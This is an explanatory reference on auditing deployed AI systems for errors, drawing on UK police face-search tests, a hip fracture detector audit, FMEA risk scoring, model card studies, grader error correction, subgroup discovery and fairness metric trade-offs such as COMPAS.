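# Auditing live AI systems for errors: from test groups to the people a deployed system affects

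## What the audit asks, and why test results may not hold for live users

An audit of a live AI system is a structured examination of a system that is in use, or about to enter use, based as far as possible on real cases. One such system is the software UK police use to search custody photographs for an unknown face. In the tests behind the National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), the software at one setting wrongly proposed somebody in 9.9% of searches for Black women and 0.1% of searches for white women when the woman was not in the database. The testers used pictures of 401 volunteers and a database of about 180,000 images, whereas police run about 25,000 searches a month against some 19 million images, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of the findings.

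An auditor of such a system wants to know which errors the testing found, whom they affected in the test, and what they will do to the people the system acts on in real use. Careful records show most of what happened in the test. The effects in real use are harder to establish, because the auditor has to forecast them from tests on different people and pictures, and later check the forecast. Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild*, describe AI evaluation as predominantly offline and finished before deployment, although many of the most consequential behaviours emerge only afterwards.

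### Errors and the people they reach

An error is an output that is wrong, or one that is right for a reason that will fail in other cases. The second half of that definition comes from *The medical algorithmic audit* (Liu, Glocker and colleagues, 2022). The paper includes the example of a model that was meant to detect collapsed lungs on chest X-rays but had learned to spot the chest drain, the tube that doctors insert to treat the condition. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the model scored 0.94 on images with drains and 0.77 on images without them, the group that includes patients whose collapsed lungs nobody has noticed yet.

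A failure mode is a pattern of errors that recurs under identifiable conditions. One hip fracture detector, for example, had an overall error rate of 2.5% but was wrong on half of the cases with abnormal bones or joints. Failure modes are more useful for forecasting than single errors because an auditor who knows what condition triggers the errors can check whether it is more common where the system will be used. If it is, the errors will probably be more common there too.

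The test population is the people or cases on which someone evaluated the system before or outside normal use. The live population is the people or cases the deployed system acts on, including people who never use it. Calling the live population "users" is therefore misleading. In police face search, the users are the trained operators who run the search and review the candidates, and the investigating officers who receive any match, so an auditor who surveys users will hear only from police officers. The system tries to identify an unknown person in a picture but, as the National Physical Laboratory points out, a false match directly affects someone else, whose custody photograph is in the database and who may become a suspect in a case they know nothing about.

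### Counting right and wrong decisions

Suppose a system screens 1,000 people for a condition that 100 of them have. The auditor knows the correct answer for each person, called the ground truth, and sorts the system's decisions into four cells.

| | Has the condition | Does not have it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| System flags the person | 90 (right) | 90 (false positives) | 180 |
| System does not flag the person | 10 (false negatives) | 810 (right) | 820 |
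| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Every common error rate is one cell divided by one total:

- Prevalence, the share of the population that has the condition: 100 / 1,000 = 10%.
- False positive rate, the share of people without the condition whom the system wrongly flags: 90 / 900 = 10%.
- False negative rate, the share of people with the condition whom it misses: 10 / 100 = 10%.
- False discovery rate, the share of flagged people who do not have the condition: 90 / 180 = 50%.

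So a vendor could truthfully report the same 90 mistakes as a 10% error rate or a 50% error rate. Some audits instead divide by everyone in the group, which gives the false positive share (90 / 1,000 = 9%). When the condition is rare, this figure is easy to confuse with the false positive rate because the two are almost equal.

The choice of divisor has caused disputes. The news organisation ProPublica accused COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to predict reoffending, of discriminating against Black defendants because its false positive rates differed by race. The developer replied that the tool was calibrated, meaning that a given score corresponded to the same rate of reoffending in each group. Vadlamani and colleagues conclude from this that an auditor must choose the criterion before the analysis, since the same data can otherwise support opposite verdicts.

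Most of these systems produce a score and flag, match or recommend a case when its score is above a threshold. In face search, the "condition" is that the person in the picture is somewhere in the database. At a threshold of 0.9, the police software found 91.9% of the people who were there and proposed no false candidates. At 0.8 it found 99.0%, but 2.7% of searches for people who were not there brought up a false candidate. At 0.7 it found 99.8%, and the false candidate rate rose to 32.6%. Lowering the threshold from 0.8 to 0.7 therefore found less than one more person per hundred who were there, and added about thirty false alarms per hundred searches for people who were not.

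Somebody has to choose the threshold. Wilding and Boffey, in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, reported that police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024 and ordered a higher threshold, which greatly reduced it. They reversed the order the following month after forces complained about losing investigative leads. Under the higher threshold, the share of searches with a potential match had dropped from 56% to 14%. The Home Office and the police chiefs' council would not tell the reporters which threshold police now use. The Home Office states that the operational setting finds a true match in over 99% of searches. In laboratory tests, the software reached that level only at thresholds of about 0.8 and below, where false candidates also appear. The error rate depends on the threshold, so an auditor who cannot learn the threshold cannot report the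 rate.

### Why live results differ from test results

Results from even a careful test at the right threshold may not hold in live use. Distribution shift is any difference between test and live cases that can change how often the system errs. Several such differences tend to occur together.

The people police search for differ from the people in the test. The laboratory weighted six groups, defined by sex and ethnicity, equally. At a threshold of 0.7, Black women made up 37% of the top-ranked false candidates and white men 4%. When the laboratory reweighted the searches to match police arrest records, those shares became 9% and 29%. The chance that a search for someone outside the database would return any candidate fell from 34% to 13%. The laboratory concludes that the mix of people police search for can matter more to the outcome than the bias of the algorithm. That is true of the totals,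 but it is only limited reassurance, because Black women account for about 1% of the arrests in those records and still make up 9% of the false candidates.

Prevalence also differs, and this can sharply raise the false discovery rate even when the system's false positive and false negative rates stay the same. If the screening system in the table keeps both rates at 10% but is used in a population where 10 people in 1,000 have the condition instead of 100, it catches 9 of the 10 and wrongly flags 99 of the other 990. Its false discovery rate rises from 50% to 92%.

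Something like this probably happens in face search. In the laboratory, 3,513 of 7,427 searches, nearly half, were for someone in the database. The Scottish Biometrics Commissioner, who oversees police use of biometric data in Scotland, counted 81 matches from 4,006 live searches across two databases, or about 2%. This is a yield, not an error rate, because an empty result is correct when the person is not in the database. It also doesn't show how many of the people sought were in the database. But if 2% of the searches were for someone in the database, and the laboratory's average rates at a threshold of 0.8 held, about 57% of the searches that returned a candidate would be for someone who was not in it. With the laboratory's mix, the figure is about 3%.

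The images and the database also differ between the test and live use. The volunteers' faces were in focus and fully in frame, with about 200 pixels between the eyes, while police pictures come from CCTV, dashcams, doorbells and social media. The stored images can be poor too. Biometric Update's *Poor quality images hold Scottish police facial recognition matches to 2%* reports that an official review found a "sizeable portion" of custody images from 2019 to 2024 unusable for forensic matching. The live database is roughly a hundred times the size of the test one, so each search has many more chances to match a stranger who looks similar enough.

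In the laboratory, going from no threshold to 0.9 lost about 8 in 100 true matches. In live use, the brief experiment with a higher threshold cut the number of searches with a potential match by three quarters. Most of the lost candidates may have been false, or true matches may score far lower on street footage than on portraits of volunteers, in which case police lost good leads. These explanations would justify opposite decisions about the threshold, and only ground truth from live searches could show which is correct.

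Hospitals have the same problem with scanners. Liu and colleagues present brain scans from four sites in which the largest variation, before the images were corrected, was between sites. If one hospital contributes more sick patients than healthy ones, a model trained on such scans may learn to recognise the hospital instead of the disease.

People also use a system differently from how its designers or testers expected. The laboratory tested only the algorithm, not the human checking that the Home Office relies on heavily. A trained operator and an investigating officer are both meant to review each match, and the algorithm makes no decisions. Police inspectors later found this safeguard weaker than described in some cases. Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), a digest of the Guardian's coverage, reports that some investigators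 did not know that a match was intelligence rather than evidence, and that some users uploaded blurred pictures or pictures with several faces. A careful officer might lose only a few minutes to a false match, but it can lead to an arrest if the officer is careless. Wilding and Boffey wrote that forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches by November 2025, but that the number of people officers had questioned by mistake was unknown.

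Finally, conditions change after the test. Vadlamani and colleagues mention data that drift, users who adapt to the system's outputs, and unplanned uses. Developers also replace the system itself. The Home Office has bought a new face-search algorithm, and the percentages above cannot be applied to it. The thresholds cannot carry over either, because each algorithm scores similarity on its own scale.

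### Where the method comes from

Raji, Smart and colleagues, researchers at Google and the non-profit Partnership on AI, set out five steps for this kind of audit in *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (2020): scoping, mapping, artifact collection, testing and reflection. They argued that outside auditors can usually see only a system's outputs and tend to arrive after it has harmed people. A team inside the company can examine the training data and design decisions, and can recommend against a launch.

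One of their invented examples, a photo booth that takes the picture when the customer smiles, shows what each step involves. In scoping, the auditors establish what the product is for and whom it might harm. In mapping, they find out who built each part and list the ways the product could fail, using failure modes and effects analysis, a standard tool of safety engineering. They notice at this step that the booth may not work for some autistic people, or for people from cultures where people don't smile for photographs. In artifact collection, they gather documents such as a description of the training data, which here shows that 78% of the faces belong to people aged 45 or younger. In testing, they give the smile detector pictures chosen to cause errors. In reflection, they compare the results with the original aims and agree on remedies, such as more varied training data or a smile trigger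 that stays off until the customer turns it on. In their other example, a tool that screens reports of child abuse, the same steps might end with the company cancelling the project.

Raji and colleagues acknowledge that internal auditing has a weakness because the auditors share an interest with the organisation they examine. They also warn that designers have an idealised picture of their system, and that actual use can differ greatly from it. But their framework applies mostly before launch, when there is little actual use to examine.

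Liu and colleagues adapted the five steps to medicine, which brought them closer to live use. They divide the work between the developer, who can change the model, and the hospital, which usually cannot change it but controls how and on whom to use it. Scoping becomes a statement of the system's intended use and impact. Mapping covers the whole path of care around the system and ends with a ranking of risks by severity, frequency and how likely staff are to catch a failure in time. Liu and colleagues insist that the ranking only sets priorities and does not measure safety. In testing, the auditors read through the errors one by one, compare subgroups, and try inputs designed to make the system fail. After the reflection step, a developer might retrain the model or move the threshold, while a hospital might add human checks, exclude some patients or stop using the system.

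A hospital often lacks ground truth for live cases because nobody routinely records the correct answer, so it must rely on weaker evidence such as incident reports and staff complaints. Access to the system also varies. Internal teams can usually inspect all of it, regulators and contracted auditors some of it, and outside researchers only its inputs and outputs. Vadlamani and colleagues conclude that no single party has a complete view, since the people with the deepest technical access may miss behaviour that appears only in everyday use.

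An audit goes in roughly this order. The auditor records the errors from testing, looks for failure modes among them, and measures how the errors differ between groups in the test. The auditor then forecasts error rates in the live population, which requires different methods for systems that score people than for language models and agents. The auditor uses those rates to work out the expected consequences, so that whoever is responsible can decide whether to release the system. A trial on live cases tests the forecast before full use. The audit continues while the system runs, with reports to regulators, operators and the people whom the errors affect.

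## Recording the errors found in testing

An auditor forecasting a live system's errors often works from tests that other people ran, perhaps at another site and on an older version. What the auditor can forecast depends on what those people recorded about each error.

*Validation and algorithmic audit of a deep learning system* (Oakden-Rayner, Gale and colleagues, 2022) reports the accuracy of the hip fracture detector that failed on half of the cases with abnormal bones, and includes an audit of its errors. The detector scores each hip in a frontal x-ray and reports a fracture if the score is above 0.62. In a test on 400 hips from emergency patients at the Royal Adelaide Hospital in Australia, it did better than the five radiologists who read the same x-rays.

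### What a record holds

The record below describes one missed fracture. The patient, the score and the version numbers are fictional, but the threshold, the test counts and the two gaps in the data come from the Adelaide test.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Input | Case 217, frontal x-ray of the left hip, stored as the system received it |
| Output | Score 0.41, "no fracture" |
| Ground truth | Fracture, which a surgeon confirmed during an operation two days later |
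| System version | Detector 1.3, with image-cropping software 1.1 |
| Threshold | 0.62 |
| Group attributes | Woman, aged 84; ethnicity unknown |
| Conditions | Emergency department; bones deformed by Paget's disease; scanner model unknown |
| Severity | 4 out of 4: could cause injury or death |
| Would anyone have caught it? | Perhaps too late, because doctors often start treatment before the radiologist reports |
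| Cases tested | 200 hips with a fracture (9 missed) and 200 without (1 false alarm) |
| Cases excluded | All hips with metal implants |

If the error record includes the input, a developer can run the case again on the next version and see whether the error is gone. The record should also list the version of every component, since a fault in the cropping software can look like a fault in the detector.

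The recorded output should include the score as well as the verdict. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues also tried the system on 81 hip x-rays from Stanford University's hospital in California. Given one hip with a fracture and one without, it still scored the fracture higher about 98% of the time. But at the threshold of 0.62 it found only 75% of the fractures, compared with 95.5% in Adelaide, which would have made it unusable at Stanford. To find more than 95% there, the hospital would have to lower the threshold to 0.0001 and accept false alarms on about 12% of hips without a fracture. The team could work this out because it had kept the scores, but it could not explain the shift. *Closing the implementation gap in pre-deployment medical AI study design* (Oakden-Rayner, 2021) includes an earlier manuscript of the study, in which the team wrote that it had no reasonable explanation.

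The record needs to state the source of the ground truth, because the ground truth may be wrong. The Adelaide team established theirs from x-ray reports, later scans and surgical records, and followed patients for at least six months. Surgeons had treated 91.4% of the fractures in the larger collection from which the 400 hips came, so few of those fracture labels are in doubt. When the ground truth is one doctor's reading of the same x-ray, some of the errors recorded against the system will be the doctor's.

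Auditors use the recorded group attributes and conditions to look for patterns, so they cannot find a pattern that depends on something nobody recorded. The Adelaide team had no data on race or ethnicity, so it could not check whether the system worked equally well for different ethnic groups. It also did not know the scanner models, which can matter. Badgeley, Zech and colleagues (2019), in *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables*, found that a model could tell from a hip x-ray which type of scanner had taken it. The model's accuracy at detecting fractures fell when they balanced the test for patient factors, so some of its correct answers had probably come from clues about the patient instead of the bone. Such answers also count as errors, but an auditor who reads only the wrong answers will miss them.

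Severity describes the harm the error could cause if nobody caught it. A separate entry records whether anyone would have caught it. That depends on the hospital as much as the software, so the entry may change when the system moves to another hospital. Liu and colleagues want hospitals to report errors that staff caught in time, because another hospital may not have the same safeguards.

### Why the number of cases matters

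In the Adelaide test, the system missed nine fractures and raised one false alarm. The team had chosen 200 hips with a fracture and 200 without. In the collection they came from, 640 of 4,577 hips (14%) had a fracture, which is closer to what an emergency department sees. A hospital that saw only the list of errors would wrongly expect nearly all its own errors to be missed fractures.

The hospital can turn the list of errors into rates because it knows how many cases the team tested. In testing, the system missed 9 of 200 fractures (4.5%) and wrongly flagged 1 of 200 other hips (0.5%). At those rates, it would miss about 29 of 640 fractures and wrongly flag about 20 of 3,937 other hips.

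Oakden-Rayner and colleagues ran the system on all 4,577 hips, including the original 400. Their reported rates imply about 35 missed fractures and 35 false alarms. The projection for false alarms was too low because it was based on a single error in 200 cases, which is too few to estimate a rate reliably. The projected ratio of missed fractures to false alarms was still much closer to the result than the nine to one in the bare list.

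The record should also give the number of cases the testers left out. The team removed 18,981 of the 69,344 hips (more than a quarter) in the hospital's x-rays from 2005 to 2015 because they contained metal implants. The results therefore can't include errors on such hips, though any hospital that installs the system will still see patients with implants.

### From single errors to failure modes

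The Adelaide auditors first compared the system with the radiologists in groups they had chosen in advance, based on the patient's sex and age and the type and location of the fracture. The system did at least as well as the radiologists in every group except the nine subtle fractures. It did slightly worse on patients over 80 than on younger ones, but so did the radiologists. These results did not suggest a serious problem.

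A radiologist then looked at all ten errors and noticed that abnormal bones and joints, which nobody had labelled, were unusually common among them. These abnormalities might have been just as common among the x-rays the system got right, so the team went back through the 400 hips and labelled every one that had them, whether or not the system had been correct.

Six of the 400 hips had either Paget's disease, which disturbs the renewal of bone and can leave it misshapen, or severe deformities of the head of the thigh bone. The system was wrong on three of the six. It missed two fractures and raised the only false alarm in the whole test. That is an error rate of 50%, compared with 2.5% for all 400 hips and 1.8% for the other 394.

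The extra labelling replaced an impression with a measured rate of 50%, but with only six cases, that result is compatible with a true rate between about 12% and 88%. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues expected readers to object that such findings are statistically unreliable, and replied that the purpose is to discover where the system might fail, not to prove how often it does. This is a fair defence of the search, but it also means that the 50% is not suitable for forecasting. Liu and colleagues advise confirming any such pattern in a larger sample.

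The auditors proposed further monitoring of false alarms in patients with deformed thigh bones. If more cases confirmed the failure mode, the developers could change the system's intended use to exclude them. That would work only if someone, such as the technician taking the x-ray, could recognise these patients before the system produced its result. Liu and colleagues also warn that excluding a group may leave its members with worse care than other patients.

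In another missed fracture, the broken bone was so far out of place that a doctor would have found the case simple. A heat map of the parts of the image that most influenced the system suggested that it relied on a smooth curve along the inner side of the hip, and the broken pieces may have lined up to form a similar curve. The team thought this could be another failure mode, but cautioned that a single error was weak evidence.

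The group comparisons had not revealed this problem. For both moderately and severely displaced fractures, the system had achieved a perfect 1.000 on a measure of how reliably it scores fractures above healthy hips. But a fracture can score above the healthy hips and still fall below the 0.62 threshold, in which case the system misses it. An auditor who compares groups should therefore also count errors at the threshold in use.

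Exhaustive labelling and auditing are slow, but Oakden-Rayner accepted this on the grounds that they were the only reliable methods then available. A radiologist can recheck 400 x-rays, but not 400,000. With a test that large, the auditor can label all the errors and a random sample of the correct answers, then use the sample to estimate how many of the correct answers involve a given feature.

### Deciding which failures to deal with first

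Reading through the errors reveals only the failures that happened in the test. To look for others, a team can use failure modes and effects analysis, the tool from the mapping step of an audit. The team lists what could go wrong at each stage of a process, why, and with what result. It then scores each failure for severity, occurrence (how often it is likely to happen) and detection (how hard it is to notice in time), and multiplies the three scores to get a risk priority number. Hospitals commonly score each from 1 to 10. *Failure mode and effects analysis-guided digital redesign*, a study of how tissue samples travel from the operating theatre to the pathologist, uses these scales.

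The hip fracture audit used scales from 1 to 4 for severity and occurrence. A severity of 4 meant a catastrophic failure that could cause injury or death and an extreme loss of trust, while 1 meant no injury and no need to intervene. An occurrence of 4 meant several times a day, and 1 meant at most once in six months. The auditors did not score detection because staff could not easily have noticed most of the failures, so nearly all the failures would have received the same score.

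Here is how those scales might rank four risks of the hip system. The scores are illustrative and do not come from the audit.

| Risk | Severity | Occurrence | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| A new hospital keeps the Adelaide threshold and misses many fractures | 4 | 3 | 12 |
| A false alarm sends a patient to the orthopaedic ward | 3 | 3 | 9 |
| The system misses a fracture in a patient with abnormal bones | 4 | 2 | 8 |
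| The system rejects an x-ray with an implant, and a doctor waits for a result | 2 | 4 | 8 |

The team would start with the threshold, which seems right. The ranking at the bottom of the table is harder to defend, because a missed fracture that could kill someone ties with an absent result, which is a daily nuisance. Multiplying by a detection score would separate them. If the missed fracture scored 4 because nobody is likely to notice it, and the absent result scored 1 because the doctor would soon notice it, their products would be 32 and 8.

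The scores are also subjective. Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2012), in *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*, compared two English hospital teams' analyses of the use of two antibiotics with three years of incident reports. They found little relationship between how often the teams thought a failure happened and how often staff had reported it. The teams also rated the failures as more severe than the staff did. Some disagreement was to be expected, since staff probably don't report every incident, and those who do report one already know how it turned out. More seriously, neither team had listed missed doses, the most common failure in the reports (7 of the 22 relevant incidents). A team that had started from the hospital's own error records would have found them.

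Multiplying the scores is also a problem because a severity of 4 is worse than a severity of 2, but not necessarily twice as bad. Shebl and colleagues give the example of two failures scored on 10-point scales for severity, occurrence and detection. One scores 3, 8 and 8, and the other scores 8, 3 and 8, so both have a product of 192. Adding one point to the severity of each raises the first product to 256 but the second only to 216.

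The table's ranking also depends on how the severity levels are numbered. The false alarm has a product of 9 and ranks above the missed fracture in abnormal bones, which has a product of 8. If the team had numbered the levels 1, 2, 3 and 5 instead of 1 to 4, their order and meaning would not change, but the missed fracture would have a product of 10 and rank above the false alarm.

Some teams go further and treat the number as a measure of safety. In *Introducing a change in hospital policy using FMEA methodology*, a hospital team changing its potassium chloride solutions chose to address failures that scored above 300 first. One of them, a choice of only three concentrations, scored 9 × 5 × 9 = 405. If the team had rated frequency and severity one point lower each, the score would have been 288, below the cutoff.

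Liu and colleagues reject cut-offs of this kind and use the number only to set priorities and to give later audits a baseline. This answers the objection about safety but not the one about multiplication, because the order can still depend on how the team numbered its levels. A safer method is to sort the risks by severity and then, within each level, by how often they occur. The auditor should take these frequencies from error records where they exist. But this method always ranks a very rare catastrophe above a serious failure that happens every day, so someone still has to use judgement when reading the list.

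### Documents that pass errors on

People who receive a system from someone else rarely see the error records. They get a summary, and the information it includes about errors depends on the type of document. A model card describes one model's intended use, evaluation methods, performance and limits. A datasheet or data card describes a dataset, including where the data came from and how people collected and labelled them. It can help readers identify likely failures, as it did for the photo booth with few older faces in its training data. A system card, which developers of large language models often publish at release, describes tests of the model together with its safeguards.

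The audit summary report that Liu and colleagues propose comes closest to reporting the errors themselves. It contains the documents the auditors collected, the risk analysis, the datasets, the test results, the planned remedies and the final decisions. It covers one system in a particular setting, so a hospital can compare that setting with its own.

Model cards are the easiest of these documents to study in bulk, because developers publish many of them on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) covers the 500 most downloaded models as of January 2026. Of these, 99.6% had a model card, but the quality of the cards was "highly uneven". Having a card is therefore almost no evidence that a model's developer documented any errors.

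Studies of what model cards contain disagree in part. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) reports that more than 90% of 100 cards included evaluation metrics, while roughly 60% mentioned unsuitable uses. *AdaQE-CG* (2026) found that performance metrics, safety and ethics contributed almost nothing to the content of model cards. Cards for language-processing models were the least complete, although they made up 88% of the collection. The two studies examined different cards and scored them differently, which may explain much of the disagreement. A developer can also name a metric without giving a result, and an auditor could not use such an entry.

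Information about the data is often missing too. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face Models* (2026) examines machine-readable inventories of what went into each model. Of the inventories that linked to a research paper, 65% also named a dataset, compared with 35% of those that did not. For many models, an auditor therefore cannot check how the training data differ from the people the system will serve.

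The model card format may need to change. *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM* (2026) cites a proposal to add a field for the model's version. Without that field, nobody can tell whether a reported error applies to the version they are using. The paper also cites interviews with developers who were selective about which ethical issues they documented. A better template would not solve that problem, but legally requiring documentation might.

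These figures cover open models on one site, so they don't measure how complete commercial developers' system cards are, or how complete the files are that medical device makers give to hospitals. An auditor should ask for the error records in either case, because even a complete summary leaves out most of what is needed to recompute a rate.

### What language models add

A language model's error is often one passage in a long conversation. The record needs to include the whole transcript up to that point, the developer's hidden instructions, any files or search results the model had read, and the settings that control how much its answers vary. The same prompt can produce a good answer on one run and a bad one on the next, so the record should also give the number of runs and how many failed.

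The source of the prompts determines what the failure rate means. Suppose a model fails on 30 of 1,000 prompts. If testers wrote the prompts to provoke failures, the result shows that the model can fail, but not how often it fails in ordinary use. If the prompts are a random sample of real conversations, 3% estimates the failure rate for the users in the sample. Prompts that another model wrote to imitate users are useful only to the extent that they resemble what real users write.

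Often no single answer is correct, so testers rely on a grader (a person or another model) to label outputs as acceptable or not under fixed instructions. The wording of those instructions can change the number of errors recorded. Asked to flag "dangerous medical advice", one grader might flag only wrong doses, while another might flag every reply that doesn't recommend seeing a doctor. The record should therefore include the exact instructions and, if the grader is a model, its version. Otherwise later auditors might mistake a change in the grading for a change in the system.

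Graders also make mistakes, and these matter most when failures are rare. Suppose a grader flags 120 of 10,000 replies, an apparent failure rate of 1.2%. A check against careful human labels shows that it catches 80% of bad replies but also flags 1% of good ones. The true failure rate is then:

(1.2% − 1%) / (80% − 1%) ≈ 0.25%

About 25 replies were bad. The grader flagged 20 of them and missed 5, but it also flagged 100 replies that were fine, so the apparent error rate was almost five times the true rate.

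Testers can find the 100 false alarms by rereading the 120 flagged replies. The 5 missed replies are much harder to find, because they are among the 9,880 that the grader passed, and even a sample of 1,000 would probably contain at most one. Testers can instead mix in replies they already know are bad and count how many the grader catches. The record should include this count and the source of the planted replies, because a grader that catches obvious failures may still miss subtle ones.

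## Measuring how errors fall on groups in the test

An overall error rate can hide a group for whom the system fails far more often. In the National Physical Laboratory's test of the police face search, the overall false positive rate at a threshold of 0.8 was 2.7%, but it was 3.8% for women, 5.5% for Black people and 9.9% for Black women. An auditor who compared results only by sex or only by ethnicity would have missed the 9.9% rate for Black women.

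### Choosing the groups

Auditors usually begin by comparing groups using characteristics already recorded, such as age, sex and ethnicity. These comparisons are easy to make, but a system's errors may also differ between groups defined in other ways. Device makers who submit medical imaging AI to the US regulator also compare results across scanners, scanning protocols, disease subtypes and lesion sizes, according to *Regulatory considerations for medical imaging AI/ML devices in the United States*. For a chatbot, an auditor might compare results across the languages people write in. Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026) point out in *KAISEN* that a medical audit limited to race and sex misses gaps associated with insurance, income or housing.

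The test data often lacks labels for such groups. Liu and colleagues suggest using the ranking of risks to decide which labels are worth an expert's time. Auditors can also find a group by examining the errors, as when the radiologist in Adelaide noticed abnormal bones among the hip fracture detector's mistakes.

Error rates can also depend on combinations of characteristics. In the face search test, searches for women produced more false candidates than searches for men (3.8% compared with 1.5%). But the rate for white women was close to zero, and Asian women had a lower rate than Asian men. The difference between the sexes came from Black women, whose rate was 9.9%, compared with 0.4% for Black men.

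Groups quickly become small when volunteers are split by several characteristics at once. Splitting the 401 volunteers by sex and three ethnic groups leaves between 45 and 86 people in each group. Adding the laboratory's four age bands would make 24 groups with an average of 16 people. The laboratory reported no separate rates for the 24 volunteers of mixed or other ethnicity, because it reported only on the three largest ethnic groups in the population and in arrest records.

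### Letting software search for weak groups

Hospital records contain more possible groups than anyone could list. In *A data-driven framework for identifying patient subgroups*, Subbaswamy, Sahiner and colleagues (2024) describe a search method called AFISP and test it on a model that predicts which hospital patients will deteriorate. They used data on 60,998 stays at five hospitals in the Johns Hopkins network and chose 91 features that could define a group, including age, sex, the circumstances of admission and more than 80 illnesses.

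AFISP looks for the largest part of the data, defined by those features, on which the model falls below a minimum acceptable score. Here that was the worst tenth. A second algorithm describes the patients in that tenth with short rules such as "sepsis and anaemia". AFISP then tests whether the model scores below the minimum on everyone who fits each rule, and drops the rules where the difference is small.

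The model scored 0.986 overall (0.5 would be guessing) but only 0.81 on 562 patients with anaemia and a nonspecific lung disease, the worst of 13 weak groups. Nine of the 13 combined two features, so an auditor checking one feature at a time would have missed them. A more exhaustive program, SliceFinder, searched 34,716 possible groups and reported 748 weak ones, including all 13. Many of the 748 overlapped heavily, so the shorter list is easier to review but less complete. Neither program can find a group that is missing from the test data.

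A search like this also finds groups whose high error rates are due to chance. Suppose a system is wrong on exactly 5% of cases in every group, and the software examines 1,000 groups of 50 cases. About 12 of those groups will contain seven or more errors, an apparent rate of at least 14%. The software would report those 12, but their error rate on new cases would be about 5%. The auditor therefore has to count the errors again on cases that the search did not use.

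Subbaswamy and colleagues corrected for the number of rules they tested, but they measured the groups on the same patients they had searched to find them. One result looks doubtful. Patients with a nonspecific lung disease and no infection scored 0.92, with an interval of 0.90 to 0.95. That interval includes the minimum acceptable score of 0.944, but the reported p-value (the chance of a result at least this extreme if there were no real difference) is below 1 in 10,000. This is probably because the team ran the test on 100 random resamples of the same patients, which can make a chance result look much less likely than it is. Chance alone could hardly explain the score of 0.81, though the gap might still be smaller in new patients.

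### Audits that choose cases as they go

Checking a language model's answers can take so much expert time that testers look at only 10 to 50 cases, choosing each one based on the results so far. Ordinary p-values don't work in such an audit, because a tester who recalculates the p-value after every case and stops as soon as it looks significant will eventually report a failure even in a system that works properly.

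Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, use a betting scheme instead. Suppose a system should be right at least 80% of the time in every group that makes up 5% or more of cases. The auditor starts with a stake of 1, picks a group that looks weak, and bets that the system is right only 60% of the time there. Each wrong answer multiplies the stake by 0.4 / 0.2 = 2, and each right answer by 0.6 / 0.8 = 0.75. If the system is in fact right 80% of the time, the average multiplier is:

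0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 0.75 = 1

The auditor can't expect to gain by betting against a sound system, and the stake in that case has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, no matter when the auditor stops. If it does reach 20, the auditor can conclude that a weak group exists. Seven errors in 13 cases would be enough, since 2⁷ × 0.75⁶ is about 23. The auditor may switch groups at any point, because each bet comes before the answer and so every case is in effect a fresh one.

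In simulations, an auditor who already knew the weak group needed about 15 to 25 cases. Zhou and colleagues also audited a language model that extracts details such as housing and substance use from clinical notes. The model agreed with human labels 88% of the time overall, but agreement ranged from 58% to 100% across 28 categories. The automated auditor was not given the categories, but it learned to concentrate on the weak ones.

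Passing such an audit is harder to interpret. Zhou and colleagues set up a second bet, against the auditor's claim that the search will find a weak group. This bet can begin only after the auditor has used up a set budget of cases. If the auditor loses, the system passes, but perhaps only because the auditor searched badly. In the simulations, auditors who followed a fixed sampling plan often passed systems that did have a weak group. A failed audit doesn't give the system's error rate in live use, because the auditor went looking for hard cases.

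### Four ways to compare two groups

After choosing the groups, the auditor must decide which rates to compare. In the example below, the system makes errors at the same rates in both groups: it wrongly flags 10% of people without the condition and misses 10% of people with it. Group B is the screening population from the start of this reference, and the condition is three times as common in group A as in group B.

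| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Have the condition | 300 | 100 |
| Correctly flagged | 270 | 90 |
| Wrongly flagged | 70 | 90 |
| False positive rate | 70 / 700 = 10% | 90 / 900 = 10% |
| False discovery rate | 70 / 340 = 21% | 90 / 180 = 50% |
| False positive share | 70 / 1,000 = 7% | 90 / 1,000 = 9% |
| Selection rate | 340 / 1,000 = 34% | 180 / 1,000 = 18% |

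The gap between the groups is zero for false positive rates, 29 percentage points for false discovery rates, and 2 percentage points for false positive shares. The impact ratio, which divides a group's selection rate by that of the most selected group, is 18 / 34 = 0.53 for group B.

Which of these error rates matters depends on what happens to the people the system flags or misses. For a sepsis alarm, Roy and colleagues would compare missed cases, because a delay of hours can kill. For a model that predicts death in intensive care, they warn that a false positive can lead to premature conversations with the family about the goals of treatment. In face search, the laboratory found that a wrongly matched stranger usually belongs to the same demographic group as the person police are looking for. The false positive rate in searches for members of a group is therefore a reasonable guide to that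 group's risk of being wrongly matched.

### Why the comparisons conflict

Suppose the developer improves the system for group B until only 21% of its flags there are wrong, as in group A, and it still finds 90 of the 100 people with the condition. It can then wrongly flag only about 23 of the other 900, a false positive rate of 2.6%. The rate in group A is still 10%, so closing the first gap has opened a second: people without the condition are now almost four times as likely to be wrongly flagged in group A as in group B.

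Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, gives the equation behind this. With p for prevalence, it can be written as:

false positive rate = p / (1 − p) × false discovery rate / (1 − false discovery rate) × (1 − false negative rate)

If two groups have different prevalence but the same false discovery rate and false negative rate, their false positive rates must differ, unless the system raises no false alarms or misses every true case.

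In the COMPAS data that Chouldechova analysed, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. If the false discovery and false negative rates were equal across the two groups, the equation would give Black defendants a false positive rate about 1.6 times that of white defendants. ProPublica found that it was nearly twice as high. COMPAS also missed a smaller share of reoffenders among Black defendants than among white defendants, which raises the ratio further. So ProPublica and the developer could both be right about the numbers, and no threshold could have satisfied both. That doesn't show the tool was fair. The equation also uses recorded prevalence, and if police record one group's offences more fully, part of the difference in prevalence comes from how offences were recorded.

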